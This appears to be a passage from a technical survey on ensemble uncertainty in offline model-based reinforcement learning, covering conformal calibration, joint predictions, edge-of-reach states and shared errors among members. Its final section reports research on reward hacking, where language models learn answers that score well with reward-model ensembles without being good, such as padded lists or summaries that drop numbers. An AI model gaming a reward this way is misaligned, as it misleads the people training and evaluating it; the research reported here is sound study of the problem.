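If the spread ranks errors well, its size can be corrected with held-out data. Split conformal calibration does this without assuming that errors are Gaussian. For each of $n$ held-out cases, it divides the absolute error by the spread to get a score, then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. To cover a fraction $1-\delta$ of outcomes, it multiplies all future spreads by the score in position $\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil$. For ensemble A in the box example, every score is 10, so the multiplier is 10.

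The method guarantees that a new outcome falls inside the interval with probability at least $1-\delta$. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most $1-\delta+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds on average over cases, not at each state, and it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within an episode are not exchangeable, so each case has to be a whole episode. At least nine episodes are needed to bring the upper bound within ten percentage points of $1-\delta$. Exchangeability also fails if the policy visits new kinds of states, as policies trained offline tend to do.

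Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each rollout length, using nine episodes and testing on the tenth. On the released model, this brought one-sigma coverage to within ten points of 68 per cent at every length. Two-sigma coverage over 100 steps was still only 84 per cent rather than 95, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian and a multiplier cannot change the shape of a distribution, only its width.

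The released model may have trained on those same episodes. When rebuilt models were tested on episodes they had never seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 combinations of multiplier, test unit and rollout length. Pooled coverage over 100 steps was still 67 per cent, almost exactly right, because some intervals were too wide and others too narrow. That average therefore gives little assurance about the interval for any one episode.

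*UNIQ*, the 2026 offline method that normalises a value ensemble's spread, uses conformal calibration in a looser sense. For each held-out transition, it computes how far the ensemble's average values miss their own TD target,

$$\alpha_i = \big|\,r_i + \gamma \bar V(s_i') - \bar V(s_i)\,\big| ,$$

and divides the spread at every state by the 90th percentile of these misses. A spread of 0.5 then becomes 0.25 in a task where the percentile is 2, and 5 in a task where it is 0.1. The method makes the value estimate more cautious at states where the result is high.

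This puts different tasks on a common scale but does not calibrate the spread. The spread is not used to compute $\alpha_i$, so the guarantee covers future TD misses, not the distance between estimated and true values. The paper describes the step as a global rescaling without a guarantee for individual states. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa$ times the raw spread from its targets, with $\kappa$ chosen for each task.

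On the hopper's medium-replay data, the published ablation changes both calibration and $\kappa$, so the large gap in scores can't be attributed to calibration alone. The full method scores 59.3 with $\kappa = 0$, and the version without calibration scores 16.1 with $\kappa = 1$. The fuller results in the appendix allow a fairer comparison.

| Setting | Half-cheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, medium-replay | Walker, medium |
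|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, $\kappa = 1$ | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| Not calibrated, $\kappa = 1$ | 44.8 | 47.7 | 16.1 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated, $\kappa = 0$ | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |

With the same $\kappa$, both versions fail on the medium-replay data, and removing the penalty fixes the failure. Calibration may have helped on the other three datasets, but each figure comes from a single run.

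### When a wrong scale does no harm

Suppose an agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the spread from its reward. If every spread is ten times too small, making $\lambda$ ten times as large gives the same rewards and therefore the same policy. The best values of $\lambda$ that Lu and colleagues found for twelve datasets ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the datasets needed different penalties.

They also tried adjusting the weight automatically during training to keep the weighted penalty near a fixed target. With a target of 1, an average spread of 0.2 leads to a weight of about 5, and 0.02 to about 50, so a constant error in the spread's scale cancels out. Using the same target for all twelve datasets, the new agent averaged 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings chosen for each dataset. The new agent also used longer rollouts and a different penalty, so the automatic weight accounts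 for only part of the improvement.

A single weight cannot correct a spread that is wrong by a varying factor. Multiplying RWM-U's spread by 6.6 makes it right at one step but still 4.7 times too small over 100 steps. This may not matter for a reward penalty, which, as Singh points out, only has to cover the model's one-step error at each state the policy visits. It does matter to anyone who uses the spread to judge how far a simulated robot has drifted from where the real one would be.

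A penalty can also work poorly even when it ranks errors correctly. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, and the ensemble variance ranked errors about as well as the standard deviation did. Yet the variance never led to high scores on the hopper in Lu and colleagues' search for the best settings, although it gave large gains on the half-cheetah. Squaring makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the rest, and no choice of $\lambda$ can undo this.

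Some methods compare the spread directly with another quantity, so even a constant scaling error in the spread harms them. Infoprop, which removes the effect of disagreement from simulated states, kept 27 per cent of each draw's distance from the ensemble's average in the box-pushing example. If the members' disagreement were ten times too small, it would keep 97 per cent and treat nearly all the variation as genuine noise. Thompson sampling has a similar problem, because an agent whose value functions are too alike will hardly explore.

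Tuning a weight also usually requires trials outside the learned model, so an engineer who has only a fixed dataset would benefit from a spread that is already the right size.

### Joint predictions

Ranking and coverage examine one prediction at a time, so they can miss differences that appear only when several outcomes are predicted together. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands the same way, but the agent does not know which way and considers heads and tails equally likely. For a single toss, the agent should predict a 50 per cent chance of heads with either coin. For two tosses, it should give each of the four sequences a probability of one quarter with the fair coin, but with the other coin it should give two heads and two tails a probability of one half each.

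An agent that earns 1 for every head needs to know this. Over ten tosses, the fair coin earns 5 on average. The agent does better by trying the unknown coin first, keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin if it lands tails. This earns 10 half the time and an average of 4.5 the other half, or 7.25 on average overall.

A joint prediction assigns a probability to a whole set of outcomes. For an ensemble of $N$ members and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_\tau$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$, it is

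$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \frac1N\sum_{m=1}^N\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} P_m(y_t\mid x_t).$$

The ensemble's joint prediction multiplies each member's probabilities for the individual outcomes, then averages these products across members, so each member predicts all the outcomes from one consistent hypothesis. For the same reason, a rollout that treats the ensemble as a posterior keeps the same member throughout. If a coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, two members that each predict one of these cases reproduce the joint distribution of its tosses exactly, whereas a single network that predicts 50 per cent for every toss can only represent a fair coin.

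The same distinction affects the uncertainty of a plan. Suppose a route has two parts, and the members' estimates of each part's travel time have a standard deviation of 1 minute. If each member makes the same error on both parts, the total has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If the errors are unrelated, it is about 1.4 minutes.

The Neural Testbed generates artificial classification problems in which a random neural network sets the probability of each class at every point of a plane. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points. The score, where lower is better, is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the method's predictions, either for one new point or for ten new points jointly.

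| Method | One point | Ten points jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Approximate posterior sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when predicting single points, and they also differ little on a standard measure of calibration. When predicting ten points jointly, the plain ensemble is no better than one network. The ensemble's score for ten points is about ten times its score for one, roughly as expected if the members' disagreement carried no information about how the outcomes are related. Adding prior functions closes most of the gap to posterior sampling, which needed far more computation.

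Osband and colleagues then used most of these methods for Thompson sampling in a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, leaving out posterior sampling because it required too much computation. Methods with better joint predictions lost less reward over 50,000 decisions, while the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to the reward lost. This is good evidence that joint prediction matters for exploration, at least where actions have no later consequences.

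In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove that a model can predict single outcomes almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. They also prove that a model's decisions are nearly optimal if its joint predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers decisions whose reward depends on the outcomes predicted jointly, so a test on ten points is weak evidence about a decision that depends on a thousand.

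Epistemic neural networks take a random number or vector $z$ as an extra input, and each value of $z$ gives one consistent set of predictions. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ selects a member. Another special case is the epinet, a small addition to a single network that ERSAC can use in place of an ensemble. In the linear-Gaussian case, an epinet trained with suitable label noise approaches the exact posterior as the dimension of $z$ grows, much as perturb-and-fit produces exact draws.

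On ImageNet, an epinet made much better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for single images were about as good as the base network's alone. ImageNet's labels are fixed, unlike TD targets.

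## Does the penalty correct model error?

Disagreement usually ranks a dynamics model's errors fairly well, and offline agents that penalise it tend to earn more reward than agents that don't. Researchers have mostly explained this with the following argument:

1. Offline methods that train in a learned model without a penalty fail.
2. Learned models have errors, and training exploits them.
3. The penalty is larger where the errors are larger.
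4. Therefore the penalty works by keeping the policy away from the model's errors.

The first three statements have reasonable evidence behind them, but the fourth does not follow from them. Methods without a penalty could be failing for another reason that the penalty also fixes. One way to test this is to give the agent a perfect model. If model errors cause the failure, the agent should then need no penalty.

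### Replacing the model with the true dynamics

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the usual offline procedure, in which the agent trains on short simulated rollouts from states in the dataset, but replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement between models, so every disagreement penalty is zero. MOPO's penalty on predicted noise is also zero, because MuJoCo has no noise. Methods that differ only in their penalty then become the same algorithm, and the penalty's weight has no effect.

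The table gives D4RL scores before and after the change. The "before" scores are from MOBILE, a strong 2023 method that penalises disagreement about the value of the next state.

| Robot | Medium data | Mixed data | Medium-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

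The score fell by more than 80 per cent on five of the nine datasets. The half-cheetah agents largely kept their performance, but a perfect model should not have made any of these agents worse. Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones on the walker's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they had tuned its penalty weight for this experiment.

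### States that training never updates

The cause lies in the TD targets. Suppose the dataset contains only state A, rollouts last two steps, and the robot must pass through B to get from A to C. Each rollout records two transitions.

| Simulated transition | Estimate that training updates | Estimate used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | value of A | value of B |
| B → C | value of B | value of C |

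The value of C appears in the last column but never in the middle one. Whatever value the network gives C therefore passes into the value of B and then into that of A, and no amount of simulation corrects it. Sims and colleagues call C an edge-of-reach state, which some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

An error at C shrinks a little with each step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 10 becomes 9.9 at B and 9.8 at A. That alone would be tolerable, but the policy favours high estimates, so among many edge-of-reach states it moves towards the one that the network overestimates most. The network also generalises, so raising its estimate for B can raise its estimate for C. If C's estimate stays 1.2 times B's, each round of training multiplies both by $0.99 \times 1.2$, or about 1.19, and after 100 rounds they are about 30 million times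 larger.

Sims and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an open plane, where the state is a position and each action shifts it by a known amount. Rollouts started in a central square and lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. The agent improved for about 25 epochs, then began to drift towards places it had not tried. After about 160 epochs it was reaching the edge, and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

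They then inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else. This affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training, yet the agent learned the task. This is very direct causal evidence for the plane, but the evidence on MuJoCo is less direct because the correct values are not available there.

### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

Part of that evidence comes from agents that train in a learned model, as offline agents normally do. Without a penalty, the value estimates on the walker's medium-expert data grew past $10^{10}$. For the agent to reach such values by exploiting falsely high reward predictions, the model would have to predict a reward of $10^8$ at every step, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times itself.

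The simulated rewards averaged 3.96 per step on this dataset, both in the model and under the true dynamics. On two other datasets, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones, at 4.89 against 5.01 for the half-cheetah and 2.37 against 2.44 for the hopper.

These averages do not show that the model predicts the next state correctly. A model could place the walker in a state it cannot reach and still predict a plausible reward there. But a reward of 4 at every step gives a value of only 400, so this kind of error cannot account for values in the billions.

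### Pessimism about values

If the problem lies in untrained value estimates, an ensemble of value functions should detect it. Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), has no dynamics penalty. Like EDAC, it trains several Q-functions (ten in most tasks) on a shared target that uses their minimum, and it adds a term that encourages diverse gradients. On the plane, the Q-functions disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent with the corrected values.

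The same minimum has a different effect in EDAC, which trains only on recorded transitions. The recorded actions come from old policies, while the actions in the targets come from the current one, so the minimum penalises any action unlike those in the data. RAVL trains largely on rollouts of its current policy, so the actions in its training data match those in the targets. Mainly the states at the ends of rollouts remain unfamiliar, and the policy is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

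Over the nine datasets in the table above, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics lowered the penalised method's average score from 96.7 to 38.5 but raised RAVL's from 93.8 to 96.0. The comparison slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned its diversity term for the true dynamics, while the penalised method had no penalty left to tune. With learned models on twelve datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3, MOBILE 80.0 and EDAC 76.0. An agent can therefore come close to the best penalised method of the time without a penalty on the dynamics model's uncertainty.

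### What remains of the original explanation

The experiment shows that these methods can fail without any model error. It does not show that model errors are harmless, and they are still the reason for using short rollouts. A designer with a perfect model could simulate whole episodes, which would eliminate the edge-of-reach problem. The experiment also does not contradict the MOPO bound, which assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy for the penalised model. Short rollouts with untrained values at their ends violate that assumption.

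Sims and colleagues argue that dynamics penalties work mostly by accident, because edge-of-reach states and uncertain predictions both tend to lie far from the data. They measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value functions on three datasets and found 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations make their account plausible, but the penalty may also do something else. Yu and colleagues got better results by penalising the true model error than by using no penalty, but this does not establish that the gain came from correcting model error. True errors are also likely to be larger far from the data, so penalising them could lower the untrained values too.

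Sims and colleagues probably go too far in extending their conclusion to every method with a dynamics penalty, including MOReL. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL can simulate up to 500 steps, so with a perfect model it would not reduce to the short-rollout algorithm that failed.

The standard benchmarks may also understate the importance of model errors because, as Sims and colleagues acknowledge, the models learned on them are very accurate over short rollouts. When they applied RAVL to harder tasks in which the agent sees only images, keeping a disagreement penalty improved performance. In such tasks, an agent may need protection from both problems.

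### Longer rollouts without a penalty

Another remedy for untrained values at the ends of rollouts is to make the rollouts longer. This is one of the main ideas behind NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues that treats an ensemble as a posterior and does not penalise disagreement. Following a rollout of $H$ steps, the value of its first state is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^H Q(\text{last state}).$$

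With $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces an error in the final value estimate to 95 per cent of its size after a 5-step rollout, 53 per cent after 64 steps and 0.6 per cent after 512. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on a value estimate that may be very wrong and more on simulated rewards, which are less biased as long as the model stays accurate.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The table shows the results when Ni and colleagues fixed the length instead of ending each rollout based on disagreement.

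| Dataset | Stopped by disagreement | 256 steps | 10 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 78.6 | 75.8 | 66.9 | 41.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 109.5 | 108.0 | 98.7 | 71.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 54.2 | 39.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 114.8 | 115.8 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Walker, medium | 106.4 | 60.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 120.7 | 118.4 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

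Short rollouts without a penalty failed on the hopper and the walker and did much less damage on the half-cheetah. Sims and colleagues had found the same pattern on these datasets with a perfect model. These results, from two teams using different algorithms, suggest that rollout length is a major cause of the collapse.

Rollouts this long were feasible partly because Ni and colleagues normalised the hidden features of each dynamics model, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

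NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but only to end a rollout once disagreement passes a threshold. The method requires the worst errors to lie beyond the threshold, but the spread doesn't have to be the right size. The value at the end of a stopped rollout may still be untrained, but it usually counts for much less. The agent also has other safeguards, including a standard method for reducing overestimation in its critics and a tuned share of real transitions in its training data. Ni and colleagues describe a large share as a softer way to limit trust in the model.

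Small dynamics penalties barely changed NEUBAY's average score on D4RL locomotion, possibly because long rollouts leave less for a penalty to correct.

### A bandit with one untried arm

Dropping the penalty also lets the agent learn after deployment. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit version of the earlier example, in which the dataset covers only one of two actions. The covered arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the deployed agent has 100 pulls. In their trained ensemble, the members' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried arm as for the covered one.

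Suppose the average prediction is 0.5 for both arms, with a spread of 0.03 for the covered arm and 0.3 for the other. With a penalty weight of 1, the arms score 0.47 and 0.20. The penalised agent takes the covered arm every time, so it never sees a result that could change its choice.

An agent that maximises its average return over the ensemble members has a reason to experiment if it can remember past rewards. A simple rule is to pull the untried arm ten times, keep pulling it if it gives a reward more than five times, and otherwise return to the covered arm. If all reward probabilities for the untried arm are equally likely, this rule gets an average reward of 60.2, compared with 50 for always pulling the covered arm. The table gives the expected reward in three cases.

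| True probability for the untried arm | Always the covered arm | Test, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79.1 |

Testing loses about 3 when the untried arm is bad and gains about 29 when it is good. Without memory, the agent could not use the results of its test and would expect 50 from either arm. Bayes-adaptive policies use their memory to work out which environment they are in. NEUBAY trains such a policy by hiding which ensemble member generates each rollout, so the policy has to infer the member from what happens.

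### Where averaging wins and where caution wins

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, which they sorted by the quality of the recorded behaviour and how much of the environment it covered. The table counts the datasets on which NEUBAY's score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Kind of dataset | Number | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
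| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

As in the bandit, averaging is more competitive where the recorded behaviour leaves room for improvement. The counts are somewhat generous because NEUBAY's results often varied a lot between runs, which makes a statistical difference harder to establish. On random hopper data, for instance, it scored 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5.

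Cautious methods still scored higher overall. On the NeoRL locomotion tasks, whose data cover a narrower range of behaviour than D4RL's, NEUBAY averaged 64.7 and the best cautious method 73.3. In the antmaze tasks the averages were 28.8 and 64.9, and NEUBAY almost never reached the goal in the two large mazes. Ni and colleagues count seven new best scores, but at least one is the best only among model-based methods. On a dataset for turning a pen with a robot hand, NEUBAY scored 91.3, while ReBRAC, which uses no dynamics model, scored 102.8. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, as most of the competing teams had done.

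The bandit explains only some of these results. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose slightly on NeoRL. They suggest that a single observation in these tasks is often enough to identify the ensemble member. In the four antmaze tasks that NEUBAY could partly solve, removing the memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3, presumably because the agent has to remember what it has learned about the maze. NEUBAY's success on locomotion tasks is therefore mainly evidence for long rollouts, while the evidence for adapting after deployment comes more from the bandit and the mazes.

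The D4RL locomotion average also fell with smaller ensembles, from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5.

### Other agents that train on sampled members

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) also trains a policy with memory on environments drawn from an ensemble. Its method, SOReL, uses prior functions to keep the members diverse. SOReL is meant for people who cannot test in the real environment, so it also has to predict the policy's performance and choose its own settings from the dataset.

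SOReL predicts the policy's return by running it in the sampled environments and taking the median. On data the researchers collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, the median was off by an average of 120 points for the half-cheetah and 70 for the hopper. A standard method for estimating a policy's value from data was off by 470 and 550 respectively. The half-cheetah figures leave out the dataset sizes at which SOReL's check flagged its uncertainty as unreliable.

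That check uses a quantity called the posterior information loss. For Gaussian models with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and one predicted component, it is the average over states and actions of

$$\frac{(\bar\mu - \mu^\star)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the true mean. The first term is the error of the ensemble's average and the second is the disagreement. SOReL looks for settings that make the sum small and the two terms roughly equal. Suppose three models predict that a box will move 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and it moves 1.8 metres on average. The error term is 18 and the disagreement term is 1.3, which is a sign that the ensemble is confident and wrong.

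Fellows and colleagues prove that this loss limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one. The guarantee is weak in practice because, with a discount factor of 0.99, the loss would have to be below 0.000025 to guarantee a shortfall within a tenth of its maximum. The theorem also concerns the states that policies would visit, whereas SOReL measures the error term on the dataset. They still recommend some pessimism where the data are sparse, and acknowledge that specialised methods can do better on standard benchmarks.

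In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to teams of agents that each see only part of the environment. They draw one ensemble member for each simulated trajectory and train the team's joint policy to maximise its average return. They also refine the models in stages until the information loss on held-out data stops changing. Because the held-out data come from the same dataset, this check, like SOReL's, cannot test the models on states that the data do not cover.

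Other methods combine averaging with caution. MAPLE (2021), as Ni and colleagues describe it, trained a policy with memory on an ensemble but kept short rollouts and a penalty. MoDAP (2024) has no penalty but continues adjusting its models during policy training to keep them diverse. ADM-v2 (2026) simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. Its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was light, so some designs with long rollouts still need a penalty.

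### When the posterior leaves out the true environment

The main objection to averaging is that it relies on the ensemble containing a model close to the true environment. Ni and colleagues bound how much a Bayesian agent can lose, but their proof assumes that the posterior gives the true environment nonzero probability. A hundred trained networks are unlikely to include it exactly, and they may all be far from it where there are no data.

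In the bandit, suppose every ensemble member estimates the untried arm's reward probability at between 0.6 and 0.9, but the true probability is 0.1. The untried arm is better in every environment the agent trains on, so the agent never learns that returning to the covered arm can increase its reward. It keeps pulling the bad arm even after a long run of failures and collects a reward of about 10 over 100 pulls, while an agent with a large enough penalty would have collected 50. Memory helps the agent infer which member it is facing, but doesn't let it infer that every member is wrong.

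Ni and colleagues suggest that limits in modelling the posterior may explain NEUBAY's weakness on narrow datasets. Adding a penalty raised some scores on narrow data but lowered scores in the antmaze tasks, so it did not reliably correct the weakness.

Averaging also assumes that the agent can safely experiment. An agent that pulls a bad arm ten times loses a few points, but a delivery robot that tests the ice on a frozen pond may not get a second try. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses.

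## When all members extrapolate alike

An agent that averages over its ensemble does badly when every member overestimates the same action's value. Penalising disagreement does not help, because members that make the same mistake give similar estimates. Adding more members of the same kind doesn't help much either.

### Shared and individual error

Write the error of member $i$ at some input as $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the part that all members share and $u_i$ is the member's own part. Suppose these parts are independent, every member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The shared part then has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each individual part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. For an ensemble of $N$ members with average error $\bar e$,

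$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2\right] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Averaging shrinks only the individual parts. The formula on the right is the expected variance among members, and the shared part cancels out of it.

With an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the average of five members still has an error variance of 0.68. Infinitely many members would leave 0.6. The expected variance among members is 0.4, however many there are. (Dividing by $N$ instead of $N-1$ gives 0.32 for five members.)

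Some correlation between the members' errors is normal. If the true value and the members' predictions are all independent draws from one posterior with variance $v$, each error has variance $2v$. Any two errors have covariance $v$, because both are measured from the same true value. The errors of perfect posterior draws therefore have a correlation of 0.5, and an ensemble is overconfident when the correlation is higher.

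| Correlation between errors | Error variance, average of five | Expected variance among members | Typical error of a very large ensemble, in multiples of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

The members' predictions alone are not enough to detect an error that all members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for ensembles of models that score the quality of text, and the argument applies to any ensemble. If the true value were higher by $h$ and every member's error were lower by $h$, all the predictions would be the same. For example, if five thermometers read 21 degrees, the room may be at 21, or it may be at 19 with all five reading two degrees too high.

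Measuring the error that all members share requires an outside reference, and noise in the reference looks like shared error. If the shared variance is 0.6 and the reference has an independent error with variance 0.3, the measured shared variance is 0.9. With two references whose errors are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of measured errors gives the shared variance, because the noise cancels out.

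### Straight lines beyond the data

One cause of shared error is the networks' architecture. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and training bends it only where there are data. Beyond the last data point, the final linear piece continues.

Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is $x^2$, where $x$ is its speed in tens of km/h, and the data stop at 30 km/h. A good fit has a slope of about 6 there, so it continues in a straight line as $6x - 9$. At 60 km/h it predicts 27 metres, but the car needs 36. The error, $(x-3)^2$, grows with the square of the distance from the data.

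Three members with final slopes of 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 have a spread of 0.5 metres at 60 km/h, and their average is wrong by 9 metres. At 120 km/h the spread is 1.5 metres and the error is 81 metres. The spread grows outside the data, but the error grows much faster.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured this effect on the function $r^{-2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, an ensemble's average error was 2.42, and the disagreement among its members was only 0.09 times that error. They attribute the agreement to the ReLU members all continuing in the same direction.

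Smoother networks have similar problems. When Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with GELU units, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, 14 of 15 networks continued in nearly straight lines beyond both ends of that range. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

There are exceptions. A ReLU network can extrapolate $|x|$ almost perfectly because the function consists of straight lines and the data contain its one bend. Rocha and colleagues also discuss a 2024 result by Kang and colleagues, in which networks with many inputs tended towards a constant far from the data. This constant was roughly the best single guess for the training set. Such behaviour keeps predictions from growing without limit, but ensemble members that all predict the same constant still agree.

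### Data that do not bear on the question

The dataset can also cause shared error, whatever the architecture. Young gives an example with two regions and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from the first region, where labels are fair coin flips regardless of the bit. The task is to predict a label in the second region, where every label equals the bit.

A million labels from the familiar region contain no information about the bit. The best prediction is still 50 per cent, and if every member makes it, each has an error of one half and their spread is zero. A single label from the other region would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty is epistemic, even though more data from the familiar region cannot reduce it. Similarly, the delivery robot would not learn how thick the ice on the pond is from ten thousand more trips by road.

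If data collection occasionally reaches the missing region, a larger dataset helps, but slowly. When one observation in a thousand comes from that region, a dataset of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none from it.

More data from the familiar region can even increase the uncertainty. In a Gaussian-process version of the example, a hidden factor affects only the unseen region. Going from 2 to 32 familiar observations raised the uncertainty due to that factor from 0.0115 to 0.0145. The extra data sharpened the prediction under each hypothesis about the factor, so the difference between hypotheses mattered more.

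### Larger networks disagree less

The individual part of the error can also shrink while the shared part stays. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from an ensemble whose members are ensembles. Averaging $M$ networks within each group divides the individual variance by $M$, so the group averages move closer together as $M$ grows. The networks within each group still disagree, but comparing the group averages does not reveal this.

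Kirsch showed this with 24 image classifiers. Combining them into fewer, larger groups reduced the disagreement between groups and gradually made it less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network, because a wide layer sums the contributions of many units. In ensembles of ten classifiers for handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced disagreement on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Suppose each network in the earlier example acted like an average of ten smaller ones. The shared variance would still be 0.6, but the individual variance would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. With five members, the error variance of the average would fall only from 0.68 to 0.61, while the spread would fall by more than two thirds.

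The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, but Kirsch acknowledges that it isn't proof. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide digit classifier, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the extraction method was designed to make the sub-networks differ, so it may have created some of that disagreement.

Kirsch also argues from the theory of infinitely wide networks that all members converge to the same function. This is true only if the untrained networks output zero. Otherwise, part of each member's random starting function survives training, as the formula for wide networks showed.

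Less disagreement doesn't necessarily make an ensemble worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs. The wider digit classifiers were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, even though they disagreed less on both. Disagreement can still rank inputs correctly when its size is wrong, as with a spread that is ten times too small.

### Common pretraining

Ensemble members have another source of shared error when they are used with large language models. Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Ensembles of reward models are a common defence.

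Researchers usually build such an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained network several times. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether that gives enough variety. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. On familiar data, all 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate. But when two of them came from different pretraining runs, they gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

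They then compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The language model generated several candidate summaries of each online post, and the ensemble picked one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary output of the language model.

| Reward model | Preferred |
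|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining the members differently more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. But the larger model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues compared outputs using a language model without access to those data, they found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

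Some errors survived in every ensemble because averaging could not remove errors that all the members shared. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of answers in the preference data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

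The pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew their text from the same collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a more varied ensemble, with evaluators from four model families. It used their average judgement of whether a solution was correct as the reward for training a model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

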